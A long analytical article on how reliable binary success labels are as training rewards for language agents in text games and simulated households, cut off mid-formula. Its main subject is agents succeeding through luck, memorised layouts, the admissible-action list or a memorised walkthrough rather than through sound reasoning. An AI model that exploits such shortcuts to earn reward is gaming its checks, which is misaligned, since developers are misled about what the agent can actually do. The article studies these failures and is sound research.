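# How reliable success labels are as rewards for language agents in text games and simulated households

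## Text environments and how a success label becomes a training reward

A text-based game is a simulated world that the player sees and controls entirely through text. The program describes the surroundings, the player types a short command ("open cabinet 1", "go north"), and the program prints what happened. The genre, also known as interactive fiction, emerged in the 1970s, and its most famous series is Infocom's *Zork*. Machine-learning researchers took it up because the games take little computing power to run but are hard to play. There are a huge number of possible commands and, as *TextWorld* (2018) points out, the printed text does not fully describe the state of the game, so a player has to explore and remember.

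A language agent is a large language model that acts as the player. At each step it receives the latest text, usually writes a few sentences of reasoning, and issues a command. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, containing the task and then each observation, written reasoning and action in order. When the attempt ends, the environment gives the trajectory a success label, which is a mark or score for reaching the goal. Developers then train the model on an outcome reward, which they compute only from that label or final score.

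A success label is close to an ideal reward when the only goal is to complete tasks, but it is a proxy when the goal is an agent that reasons soundly, including in houses and games it has never seen. How good a proxy it is depends first on what each environment checks.

### The environments and their scoring rules

Interactive fiction never had one scoring convention, and the research environments inherited this variety. *Text-based Adventures of the Golovin AI Agent* (2017) describes games that award points after a long series of moves, games that reveal the score only at the end, and games that report only a win or a loss.

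TextWorld, from Microsoft Research, generates text games. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark for game-playing models, uses three common kinds: Treasure Hunter, the Cooking Game and Coin Collector, which researchers make harder by adding rooms, obstacles and distractor rooms. The agent reads a description of the room and types free-form commands. The cooking games award points along the way and contain dead states, from which no sequence of commands can finish the task.

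*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household chores into text games. It takes six types of task from ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows instructions in rendered 3D rooms, and builds a matching text game for each scene. The agent must put an object somewhere, examine it under a lamp, place two of a kind, or clean, heat or cool something before placing it. There are 3,553 training games, 140 test games in familiar rooms and 134 in unfamiliar ones. The opening text names every receptacle in the room, meaning any furniture or appliance that can hold things. After that, the agent sees only what is at the receptacle it has walked to. It can type commands from a short set of templates, such as "go to", "take … from", "open", "heat … with" and "clean … with". A command that fails returns "Nothing happens", without a reason.

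An agent in ALFWorld scores 1 for completing the whole instruction and 0 for anything less. ALFRED also had a measure that gave partial credit for each condition of a goal the agent met. In Shridhar and colleagues' example, "put a hot potato on the countertop", an agent that puts a cold potato there meets one of three conditions and earns 0.33. Most later work with language agents drops partial credit and, like *Multi²* (2026), reports plain task success.

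The game engine can print an admissible-action list, which contains the commands that are valid at that moment, and many training set-ups paste it into the agent's prompt at every step. An excerpt from *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) shows a list with entries such as "go to cabinet 2", "open cabinet 1" and "take mug 1 from cabinet 1". *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses ALFWorld prompts both with and without the list, so the agents in two papers that report "ALFWorld success" may have faced rather different problems.

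*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) replaces chores with primary-school science. It simulates ten connected locations with heat, electricity, simple chemistry and living things, and sets 30 tasks in 7,200 variations. The agent has 25 kinds of action and roughly 200,000 combinations of action and object at each step, most of them pointless. Its score rises as it meets required sub-goals and between 2 and 15 optional ones, such as turning on the stove, and the environment scales the total to between 0 and 1. In the paper's sample transcript, the agent must test whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It picks up the fork, wires it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb, sees the bulb light, and moves the fork to the blue box that stands for "conductive". The score rises in stages and reaches 1.0 with that last move.

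When an environment gives partial credit, an attempt can earn points without succeeding, so the score and the yes-or-no label can differ. For this reason, *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) defines success separately from the sum of rewards. One small model in the paper's comparison averaged 31.7 points out of 100 on ScienceWorld but completed 21.1% of the tasks. If a completed task is worth 100 points, about a third of the model's points came from attempts that did not complete the task.

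Jericho is an interface to games written for human players, including *Zork*. The agent can type any text, and each game awards points for its own list of events. Here too, an agent can complete a game without earning every point, as *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019) reports for agents of the time on the easy game *Detective*. In *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a suite that spans all four environments, the walkthroughs of 54 Jericho games average 87 steps, against about 6 for the ALFWorld tasks. Many of the same studies also include WebShop, a simulated online store. *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both a graded task score and a strict success rate for it.

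The strongest current models can solve nearly all the tasks in the synthetic environments. Cui and colleagues found that eight of the ten best configurations solved every ALFWorld game in the suite, while GPT-6 Astra collected 24.9% of the Jericho points in 100 steps and 66.9% in 500. The training experiments mostly use much smaller open models, often versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which start out failing most ALFWorld tasks. Their success labels still vary from one attempt to the next, so the models can learn from them.

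### One task, from first observation to label

In the ALFWorld task "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet", for example, the game opens with text that places the player in the middle of a room, lists everything in it, from cabinets to sink, and gives the instruction. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) examines a set-up in which a trained agent receives, at each step, the task, a short window of past observations and actions, the current observation, and the list of admissible actions.

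Chen and Chen describe a ten-step solution that a fixed script produced without a language model. The player goes to cabinets 6, 5 and 4 in turn. At cabinet 4, the observation shows a bowl and the list of commands now includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4". The player takes the bowl, carries it to the sink, and types "clean bowl 1 with sinkbasin 1". The game prints "You clean the bowl 1 using the sinkbasin 1". The player then puts the bowl in a cabinet, and the game ends with a success.

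The engine behind the text stores the state of the room as a set of logical facts. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, the facts are that the player is at a microwave, a mug is inside it, and the microwave is closed and can be opened. The command "open microwave" replaces "closed" with "open" and leaves the other facts unchanged. In the bowl task, cleaning adds the fact that bowl 1 is clean, and the final command adds the fact that bowl 1 is in a cabinet. The goal specifies classes of object, so any bowl and any cabinet will do. The label is 1 once some bowl is both clean and in a cabinet. If this doesn't happen by the step limit, usually 50, the label is 0.

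This check does not examine the agent's written reasoning. *AutoGuide* (2024) states that an agent may produce a "think" action, which does not change the environment. In the transcripts of *ReAct* (2022), which popularised writing thoughts between actions, the game replies to a thought only with "OK." In more recent training code, the software extracts the command from the model's output and passes only that to the game. If an agent walks to cabinet 4 while writing something false, the state of the room and the label are therefore the same as if it had written something true.

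*OPID* (2026) prints a successful six-step run on the task "clean some spatula and put it in diningtable". The reasoning printed for the first step starts with a different task, putting two wine bottles in a cabinet, and proposes to start with the dining tables. The agent goes to dining table 1, sees three spatulas, and from then on reasons about the right task. The same sentences open the paper's next example, which is about wine bottles, so they may have been copied into this one by mistake. The label would have been 1 either way. If the agent did produce this reasoning, the run is a flawed success, meaning a trajectory labelled successful whose reasoning was wrong, irrelevant to the situation, or not what led to the actions.

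Wang and colleagues consider it a strength that the success label does not depend on the agent's method. In ScienceWorld, an agent may melt ice on a stove, over a campfire or by leaving it on the counter, and the simulator can verify the result in each case without a human to grade the explanation. This is a fair argument for using the label to measure the outcome, but not for using it to grade the sentences the agent wrote beforehand.

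### Two ways to train on the label

The simpler method is rejection sampling fine-tuning. The developer lets the model attempt each task several times, discards every trajectory with label 0, and trains the model to imitate the rest. Training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the kept trajectories, including both thoughts and commands. The game's text serves only as context. Each token the model wrote is therefore weighted by its trajectory's label, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

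When the samples are fresh and the label is 0 or 1, rejection sampling is nearly the same as the most basic form of reinforcement learning. The gradient of the expected reward weights each trajectory by its reward, so failures contribute nothing and successes count fully. Unlike basic reinforcement learning, rejection sampling usually trains for many updates on one fixed batch. It also favours easy tasks, because with eight attempts at each task, one that the model solves 90% of the time leaves about seven trajectories to imitate, and one that it solves 10% of the time leaves about one.

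Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the standard reinforcement learning method in this literature, also learns from the failures. It samples a group of N trajectories on the same task and scores each one against the others. In the notation of Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R³L*, the advantage of trajectory τᵢ is

A(τᵢ) = (R(τᵢ) − R̄) / σ

where R(τᵢ) is its reward, R̄ is the mean reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens in trajectories with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep each update small, but neither contains any information about which sentence was sound.

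With a binary label, the formula depends only on how many attempts succeeded. The values below are for a group of eight, the size Yu and colleagues use.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

A lone success gets seven times the weight of a success in a group where only one attempt failed. This is sensible if rare successes demonstrate behavior the model has not yet learned, but if flukes are concentrated among rare successes, the training gives the most weight to flukes.

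Every token of a trajectory receives the same advantage. If the bowl run is the only success in its group, the command that cleaned the bowl gets +2.65, but so does a detour or a false remark about where bowls are kept. In a failed run, as Shi and colleagues note, a late mistake lowers the probability of the valid reasoning that came before it. Over many groups, irrelevant tokens should appear about equally often in successes and failures, so their updates cancel. With enough samples, this works for text that has no connection to the outcome, but it also leaves any errors in that text uncorrected.

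A binary success label carries at most one bit of information about a trajectory that may run to thousands of tokens. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) likewise criticizes rewards in general for compressing everything a teacher might want to convey into a single number.

### Other causes of success

For success labels, a confound is anything other than sound reasoning that also produces success, so the label cannot serve as a measure of reasoning. (Statisticians usually use the word more narrowly, for a common cause of two variables.) Success can depend on reasoning quality, luck, regular layouts, interface leaks and task difficulty, but the training signal records only whether the agent succeeded.

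An agent can succeed by luck, for example when the bowl is in the first cabinet it opens. The fork task has two answer boxes, so a blind guess is right half the time. If bowls tend to be in cabinets across the whole benchmark, that regularity helps an agent that always searches in the same order. An interface leak is information the agent gets from the test setup, and the list of admissible actions is the obvious candidate. Cui and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 18% on TextWorld games with a minimal prompt and 39% with a prompt that included the list. In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues found that agents trained with such lists overfitted quickly and scored zero when transferred to the 3D version of the tasks.

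Task difficulty confounds the relationship between sound reasoning and success, because hard tasks make both rarer. GRPO removes part of this confound by comparing only attempts at the same task. Rejection sampling does not, unless the developer evens out the number of trajectories per task.

In well-known games, memory is probably another source of points. On the first step of *Zork I*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". Points earned from memory still count toward the score, but they are weak evidence that the agent worked anything out.

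Even if a success label always records task completion correctly, its usefulness as a reward depends mostly on how often poorly reasoned attempts succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attempts are well reasoned and that 90% of those succeed. If poorly reasoned attempts succeed 10% of the time, then by Bayes' rule 90% of the successes are well reasoned, and keeping only successes is a good filter. If poorly reasoned attempts succeed 60% of the time because the layouts are predictable, only 60% of the successes are well reasoned.

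Keeping only successful attempts also links luck to poor reasoning, even if the two are unrelated across all attempts. A badly reasoned attempt needs something else, such as luck, to succeed. The badly reasoned attempts in a filtered training set are therefore likely to be the luckiest ones too, with many moves that will not work next time.

More data also reduces some confounds but not others. A lucky guess is unlikely to keep succeeding, so larger groups and more tasks tend to average it out. But an agent can exploit a regular layout or a leaky interface on every attempt, so more sampling only reinforces that reliance, which will look like progress on test games with the same regularity.

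### What poor reasoning can mean

"Poor reasoning" covers at least four different faults, and researchers detect them with different instruments.

An agent may be wrong about its environment, for instance by treating a bowl as still in cabinet 4 after picking it up. Cui and colleagues check for such errors by replaying each trajectory against the simulator and flagging attempts to interact with something that does not exist, no longer exists, or is in another room. Their detector checks only commands, so it misses false statements that never lead to one.

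An agent may ignore its observations, but a single trajectory can hardly reveal this, since an agent that reads the screen and one that follows a habit may type the same thing. Chen and Chen therefore take a recorded moment, change one fact in the input so that the correct next action changes too, and measure how far the probability of that action moves. A value of 1 means that the agent follows the edit completely, and 0 means that the edit makes no difference.

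Wasted steps are the easiest to count. They include repeated commands that have already failed, loops, and visits to places the agent has already searched. Below the step limit, they don't affect ALFWorld's label, so a solution in 49 steps receives the same reward as one in 10.

Finally, the model's written reasoning may not affect its action. Every sentence can be true and relevant even if the command comes from elsewhere in the model's computation. Checking the sentences against the game therefore cannot show whether the reasoning affected the action. To find out, the experimenter has to alter or delete the reasoning and see whether the action changes.

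A trajectory can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The spatula run, taken at face value, starts with a false belief about the task, but it finishes in six steps, the fewest needed to walk to the table, take a spatula, clean it at the sink and bring it back.

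## Luck and repeated attempts: how one final label rewards wrong steps

ALFWorld allows an agent 50 steps per task, but Chen and Chen's script finishes a game in an unfamiliar room in 9.7 steps on average. An agent can therefore hold false beliefs, walk in circles or search at random for about forty steps and still succeed.

### How a poor attempt reaches the goal

An agent with a false belief often still succeeds but takes longer. Chen and Chen changed the game so that commands such as "take" and "clean" had a 30% chance of doing nothing. Their strongest agent was a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps. When a command failed this way, the agent repeated it in only 13 of 403 cases. It usually continued as though the command had worked and discovered the failure only when its next action on the object was impossible. These detours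 added 7.4 steps per episode, but the success rate fell only from 91.8% to 87.3%.

An agent stuck repeating a failed command can still break out of the loop in time to finish the task, and then the label is 1 and the repeated commands are rewarded too. In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026) studied such repetition in diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. They collected 208 moments in ALFWorld at which a command had just failed. One of the models, LLaDA, still preferred the failed command to a useful one. Replacing the task with ten other tasks made almost no difference, so the repetition evidently had little to do with the goal.

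Reinforcement learning does not remove all of this waste. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares a GiGPO agent with one whose training also penalised repeated, uninformative actions. On the same ALFWorld episodes, the GiGPO agent averaged 14.71 actions and the other agent averaged 12.38, and nearly all of the difference was extra walking.

In two runs of the same task printed by Shi and colleagues, success depends on whether the agent visits one armchair. The agent has to bring a keychain from armchair 2 to a dresser. In one run it circles among the same few places for 25 steps, never visits that armchair, and fails. In the other it goes there on its fifth move and finishes in eight steps. The agent in the second run had received written advice about the gaps in its search, so its success was not luck. But the developers delete the advice before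 training, and the remaining commands look exactly like those of an agent that guessed well.

Random search can also succeed if it runs long enough. In a hypothetical room with 20 places, one of which holds the object, an agent might pick a place at random each time and forget where it has been. After k visits, its chance of having found the object is 1 − (19/20)^k, which is 54% after 15 visits, 79% after 30 and 95% after 60. An agent that never repeats a visit has a 75% chance after 15 visits and is certain to find the object by the twentieth. Given enough visits, both agents nearly always succeed, so their success labels rarely differ.

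The step limit therefore affects what share of the successes are flawed. In a second invented example, 60 of 100 attempts are well reasoned and 40 are flawed. If 80% of the well-reasoned attempts and half of the flawed ones succeed, there are 48 sound successes and 20 flawed ones, so 29% of the successes are flawed. The table repeats the calculation with made-up success rates for a tighter and a looser limit.

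| Step limit | Sound attempts that succeed | Poor attempts that succeed | Flawed share of successes | Sound share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 60% | 15% | 14% | 41% |
| Medium | 80% | 50% | 29% | 38% |
| Loose | 95% | 80% | 36% | 27% |

As the limit loosens, the flawed share of successes rises towards 40%, the share of poor attempts in the whole sample. At 40%, keeping only the successes does nothing to improve the reasoning in the training set. A tight limit leaves a smaller share of flawed attempts in that set, but it also marks 24 of the 60 sound attempts as failures because they were slow. This does more harm in GRPO, which lowers the probability of everything in a failed attempt, than in rejection sampling, which only loses data.

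### What an update does with a lucky run

Consider an invented GRPO group of eight attempts at one task. Two are sound and succeed, two are poor and succeed by luck, two are sound and fail, and two are poor and fail. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives these advantages:

| Attempts | Label | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sound successes | 1 | +1 |
| 2 lucky successes | 1 | +1 |
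| 2 sound failures | 0 | −1 |
| 2 poor failures | 0 | −1 |

The advantages of the four sound attempts add up to zero, as do those of the four poor ones, so this group contains no information about which kind of reasoning is better. The update still makes the agent more likely to repeat the false claims in the poor attempts that succeeded by luck, and less likely to repeat the sensible moves in the sound attempts that failed.

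Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, separate the two sources of success with a simple formula. If the model reaches the answer by reasoning with probability p_r, and otherwise hits on it with probability p_g, its total chance of success is

p_r + (1 − p_r) · p_g

The ScienceWorld fork task has two answer boxes, so an agent that completes the rest of the task and guesses has a one-half chance of success. An agent that works out the answer 20% of the time and guesses otherwise would succeed 60% of the time, and only a third of its successes would come from reasoning. Search agents with a larger action budget have the same problem, because more detours can end at the right answer.

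GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, which also amplifies rare lucky guesses, so Wang and colleagues tried giving every success the same weight. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks rose from 34.2% to 36.6%. All four benchmarks with a small set of possible answers improved, while accuracy on MATH-500, which has open-ended answers, fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. This pattern fits the idea that amplified guesses were doing harm, although equal weights still reward a lucky guess as much as a solution.

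### Rewarded nonsense in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid and cannot pull them. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language agents that saw the grid as rows of text symbols. Their main Sokoban experiments used a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved about a fifth of the puzzles after training.

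One of the printed runs succeeds in three turns. At the start, the box is directly above the player, and the target is diagonally up and to the right of the box. The agent wrongly writes that it has reached the target and must push it, although a player cannot push a target. It then enters "right, right, up". The two moves to the right hit a wall, but the move up pushes the box next to the target. On the second turn, the agent writes that the box is on its left, although it is still directly above. It goes left twice and then up, which happens to bring it into the box's row, on the correct side for pushing. On the third turn, it correctly writes that the box is on its right and pushes it onto the target.

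The environment gave −0.3, the penalty for three moves, after each of the first two turns and +1.0 after the third. An outcome reward for the whole run raises the probability of both false descriptions along with the true one. This run alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent was lucky or whether something in the model represented the grid more accurately than its sentences did.

*RAGEN* also includes Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent crosses a slippery grid and each move goes in the chosen direction only a third of the time. In one run shown in the paper, a 7-billion-parameter agent issues a poor command, slips, and earns the reward anyway.

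The agents' written reasoning shrank during training. In Sokoban, it averaged 307 tokens at the start, 105 after 100 training steps and about 90 after 200. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward caused this, because it comes late and does not distinguish coherent reasoning from trial and error. They also trained agents without written reasoning and compared the two kinds on new tasks. Besides Sokoban, they used a "bandit" task, where the agent chooses between two options whose names hint at which one gives higher rewards. Both kinds of agent were trained with a stabilised method that keeps only the tasks on which rewards vary most between attempts.

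| Training task | Test | Success with reasoning | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | New names | 100.0% | 81.3% |
| Bandit | Names that mislead | 67.6% | 56.3% |
| Sokoban | Same kind of puzzle | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Sokoban | Different grid symbols | 18.8% | 26.2% |
| Sokoban | Larger grid, two boxes | 2.3% | 2.7% |

Reasoning helped in the bandit task, which takes a single decision. The agent's reasoning also shortened less there when the names were misleading and it had more to work out. In ordinary Sokoban, reasoning made no real difference, with a gap of only two puzzles out of 256 in the test set. When Sokoban used new symbols, the agent without reasoning did better.

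The shrinkage by itself is weak evidence of harm. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to copy move sequences from a search algorithm, and it solved 74.6% of the Sokoban puzzles, compared with 20.3% for reinforcement learning. The copied answers contained only moves, so puzzles of this size do not require written reasoning. An agent loses nothing by dropping useless sentences, but the reward would have done little more to preserve useful ones if the agent could succeed without them.

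One printed run also cannot show how common such successes are. For comparison, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, classed between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful runs on software tasks as "lucky passes", depending on the model. However, they identified lucky passes by signs such as blind retries and missing checks, and judged 12.3% of them to be valid alternative solutions.

### How an update reaches other steps

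A model uses the same parameters at every step, so an update that makes one command more likely also changes the probability of others. *Gradient Coupling* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in ALFWorld. After one training step on a single prompt and command, the probabilities of commands in other prompts had changed noticeably.

The effect is strong in text games because their prompts are so alike. At each step, the agent sees the same task with a slightly different history and chooses from a small set of commands. Liu and colleagues compared the average update direction for successful samples with that for failed ones, taking one set from the trained tasks and the other from tasks outside the training set. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the similarity was 0.87 to 0.90 in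 ALFWorld and 0.74 to 0.83 in ScienceWorld, but only 0.17 to 0.19 on maths problems. It did not fall during GRPO training.

These figures probably overstate how closely individual steps are linked, because averaging over many samples preserves what they share, such as the answer format, and cancels much of what differs. But the maths figures come from the same procedure, so the contrast needs another explanation. A plausible one is that the agent's prompts are very similar to each other.

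Training on a lucky success can make an agent worse at other games. If an agent opens the same empty cabinet three times before finding the bowl elsewhere, training on that run makes it more likely to reopen cabinets in other rooms too.

Reinforcement learning does have a way of correcting such habits, but its strength varies. Suppose the agent takes a flawed action with probability q, and the action adds r to the risk of failure. Liu and colleagues show that, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the average correction is

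−r · q · (1 − q)

Few samples contain the action if it is rare, and few show what happens without it if the agent takes it almost every time. With r = 0.2, the correction is 0.05 when the agent takes the action half the time, but only 0.018 when it takes it 90% of the time. At 90%, modest reinforcement from similar-looking successful steps can be enough to keep the agent taking the action.

Liu and colleagues describe how an agent trained to pick up an apple and heat it walks to the microwave even when the task is to cool the apple. Another agent, trained to place one object on a table, ignores the second object when the task asks for two. Each learned a sequence that its training tasks had always rewarded. To fix this, they also train the agent to judge actions as good or bad, so that it learns to represent the two kinds differently.

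### When luck averages out

The main reply to these worries is that luck averages out. Guesses fail more often than they succeed, or at least more often than sound reasoning does, so over thousands of attempts training should favor sound reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this for GRPO. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the success rate of those attempts, β the success rate of the others, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the expected advantages are

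correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, correct reasoning gets a positive push on average and flawed reasoning a negative one, without anyone grading the reasoning. For the medium step limit in the example above, these averages are +0.26 and −0.39. The signal is noisy, because a single attempt with correct reasoning gets +0.69 if it succeeds and −1.46 if it fails.

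Evidence from mathematics partly supports the argument. Wen and colleagues used a language model to check the reasoning behind a 32-billion-parameter model's correct answers, before and after reinforcement learning. When only the answer counted, the original model caught up with the trained one if both had many attempts at each problem. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed ahead on two sets of competition problems, even with 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was small or absent on other benchmarks. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose steadily during training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly every time, but many of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

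Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found less improvement. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model, accuracy rose but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%. The two studies used different models and judges, and a judge can be too strict. Ding and colleagues note that some flag harmless details such as unsimplified fractions. Still, both studies found that flawed successes persist through long training on the final answer. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports that GRPO raised the share of correct answers on logic puzzles from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the reasoning often still contained invalid steps.

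Flawed successes can also be useful for a while. When Ding and colleagues treated them as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better. An agent early in its training on a text game may likewise learn from a lucky run that the sink cleans bowls, even if everything it wrote about the bowl's location was wrong.

The averaging argument is weaker when groups are small. Suppose a group contains four sound attempts that each have an 80% chance of success and four poor ones that each have a 50% chance. In 28% of such groups, the poor attempts succeed at least as often as the sound ones, so the update favors poor reasoning or favors neither kind. With 16 of each, this happens about 5% of the time. On average, the update favors sound reasoning at both group sizes, and over enough groups the errors would cancel if the model did not change. But each update changes the model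 that produces the next attempts, so an early run of lucky successes can make a bad habit common, and the correction for common habits is weak.

The argument fails more completely when the model imitates single successes. Suppose an agent cannot yet solve a set of hard tasks by sound reasoning, but has a 5% chance of reaching the solution by luck in any attempt. If the developer samples eight attempts per task and keeps one success from each task that has any, 34% of the tasks yield a training example. With 64 attempts, 96% do. All of these examples are flukes, so the extra sampling only adds more flukes. Because rejection sampling discards the failures, the model never trains on the many attempts in which the same guesses went wrong. The model is somewhat protected if the flukes have little in common, because they then contain no consistent habit for it to learn.

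Unlike noise, a shortcut that works every time biases the reward in the same direction in every sample. In the formulas of Wen and colleagues, the shortcut raises β until it equals α. Both expected advantages then become zero, and no amount of data will favor sound reasoning. If the shortcut succeeds more often than the agent's genuine attempts to reason, β exceeds α and training favors the shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail this way when a model's biases happen to produce right answers.

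Xu (2025) argues in *The Policy Cliff* that if only the final answer earns a reward, a model that reasons coherently and one that takes a shortcut and invents a justification can both be optimal. Tiny differences in the reward then determine which behavior training produces. A small deliberate bonus or penalty can favor coherent reasoning, but an accidental difference can favor the shortcut.

In text games, a lucky guess can also become a memorized shortcut. An ALFWorld game puts its objects in the same places each time it starts. If an agent guesses for no good reason that the bowl is in cabinet 4, and is right, the same guess will work whenever that game comes up again in training. Testing the agent on new games exposes this memorization only if those games do not share the training games' pattern of object locations. Chen and Chen's script chooses its search order by how often objects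 turned up in each kind of place in the training games, and it solved all 134 games in unfamiliar rooms.

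## Regular layouts and action lists that let an agent succeed with little observation

Chen and Chen wrote a search script called Patrol to find out how little an agent has to observe to succeed in ALFWorld. The script relies on two features of the environment. Objects tend to be where they were in the training games, and the list of admissible actions shows whether the target is present. Both features help in almost every game, so they bias the reward in one direction rather than adding noise as luck does.

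### A search script that reads one fact at each stop

Before it plays, Patrol has a table of how often each class of object lay in each class of receptacle in the training games. In the task "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet", it works like this:

1. It looks up bowls in the table and ranks the receptacles in the room, which puts the cabinets first.
2. It walks to cabinet 6, opens it if it is closed, and checks one fact, whether there is a bowl. There isn't.
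3. It does the same at cabinet 5 and again finds no bowl.
4. At cabinet 4 the answer is yes, so it stops searching.
5. It runs a fixed template for cleaning tasks: take the bowl, go to the sink, clean the bowl, go to a cabinet, put the bowl in.

The script has similar templates for heating, cooling and placing objects, and for switching on a lamp. It ignores the other objects it passes and doesn't check whether its commands worked.

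Patrol solves all 134 games in unfamiliar rooms. The hand-coded expert that comes with ALFWorld solves 90.3% of them, even though it can read hidden facts about the room's state. In familiar rooms, Patrol solves 138 of 140 games (98.6%) and the expert solves 83.6%.

Patrol's two failures show that it depends on the order in which it searches locations and on its "go to" commands working. In one game, the ladle lay on the dining table that was also its destination, and the frequency table ranked that table behind 27 cabinets. Walking to 27 closed cabinets and opening them takes 54 commands, but the limit is 50. In the other game, the missing CDs lay on a desk that shared a location with the drawer where the script was standing. The command "go to desk 1" returned "Nothing happens", and the script never looked at the desk.

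Searching in order of frequency is legitimate, because bowls are usually in cabinets in real kitchens too, and it is useful for an agent to learn this. But ALFWorld's test rooms may resemble its training rooms more closely than real homes resemble each other. Chen and Chen acknowledge that Patrol's search order reflects this similarity, and that a benchmark with less regular layouts would need a weaker script for comparison. They do not report a run with a shuffled search order, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the layouts and how much from the generous step limit. Patrol needs fewer than ten steps on average, so it might still do well with a considerably worse order.

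Patrol does some observing, since the script has to check for the bowl at every stop, and that is the most important observation in a search for a bowl. But an agent can learn even whether the bowl is there without reading the description of the room.

### The action list as a second description of the room

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* points out that ALFWorld's action list contains exactly the commands whose preconditions hold. For example, "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is valid only if the player is at cabinet 4, the cabinet is open and the bowl is in it. The command is therefore listed if and only if the description mentions the bowl.

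Chen and Chen wrote a second version of Patrol that ignores the description and searches the action list for a "take" command that names the target. It also solved all 134 games in unfamiliar rooms. They then added decoys so that the list included a command to take the target at every receptacle, whether or not the target was there. The list-reading version then solved 18.7% of the games, and none of those that involve heating an object or placing two. The version that reads the description still solved all 134.

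The list also tells the agent how to spell its commands. When Chen and Chen removed it from the prompt, none of their six language models solved any game. The strongest model typed "go to coffee table 1" where the game expects "coffeetable 1". An agent that fails for this reason may still be observing the room well, so Chen and Chen don't use this condition to measure observation.

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* compares prompts with and without the action list on a larger scale, with 64 attempts at each ALFWorld task. The prompts without the list still explain the command format. The paper trains a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the game's next observation, rewarding predictions close to the real one. For comparison, it also trains one model on observations from the wrong moments and another with a coin flip as the reward.

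| Training | Success with the list | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| Correct next observations | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched observations | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Coin-flip reward | 30.4% | 14.3% |

Training on correct observations ranks first of the three methods when the prompt includes the action list, but last when it doesn't. A developer who compares methods only with the list could draw the wrong conclusion about agents that have to compose their own commands.

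The coin-flip result is odd because that reward contains no information about the game. With the action list in the prompt, training with this reward cut the share of steps without a successfully executed command from 63% to 20%. Much of the gain therefore probably came from issuing commands the game accepts, which doesn't require understanding the household better.

In a run printed in the same paper, the agent succeeds with a valid command despite bad reasoning. It stands at an open microwave, holding an apple. It writes that the microwave won't work because there is no apple inside, considers the stove burners, and finally tries "heat apple 1 with microwave 1" in case it works. The game heats the apple, and the run ends in success after 14 steps. The command is valid at that point whatever the agent believes, so an admissible-action list would include it.

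The list helps more in some environments than in others. Cui and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with and without it, and report that such privileged information can inflate success rates by up to 60%. The gains were large in ALFWorld and in a faster reimplementation of TextWorld's games, but TextWorld itself showed no similar improvement, and performance dropped in ScienceWorld. Cui and colleagues offer two reasons: some valid commands in these games make the task impossible to finish but look harmless in a list, and in ScienceWorld the list can grow so long that it fills the prompt with useless entries. ALFWorld has no such dead states, so an agent can pick plausible entries from the list without making the task impossible.

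### Editing what trained agents read

A script can show that a shortcut exists, but not whether trained agents take it. To find out, Chen and Chen built LOOKOUT, a set of tests that change the description and the list separately. They ran it on two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and on four agents that other researchers had trained from these models by reinforcement learning.

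One part of LOOKOUT takes 1,376 moments from games that the built-in expert solved and makes small edits that change the correct next action. An edit may:

- add the target at a place where the expert found nothing and moved on;
- remove the target from a place where the expert took it;
- replace the message that a command worked with "Nothing happens";
- show a closed receptacle as open and empty.

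Chen and Chen apply each edit to the description, to the list, or to both. The responsiveness to edit e is

R = σ · [π(A | edited input) − π(A | original input)]

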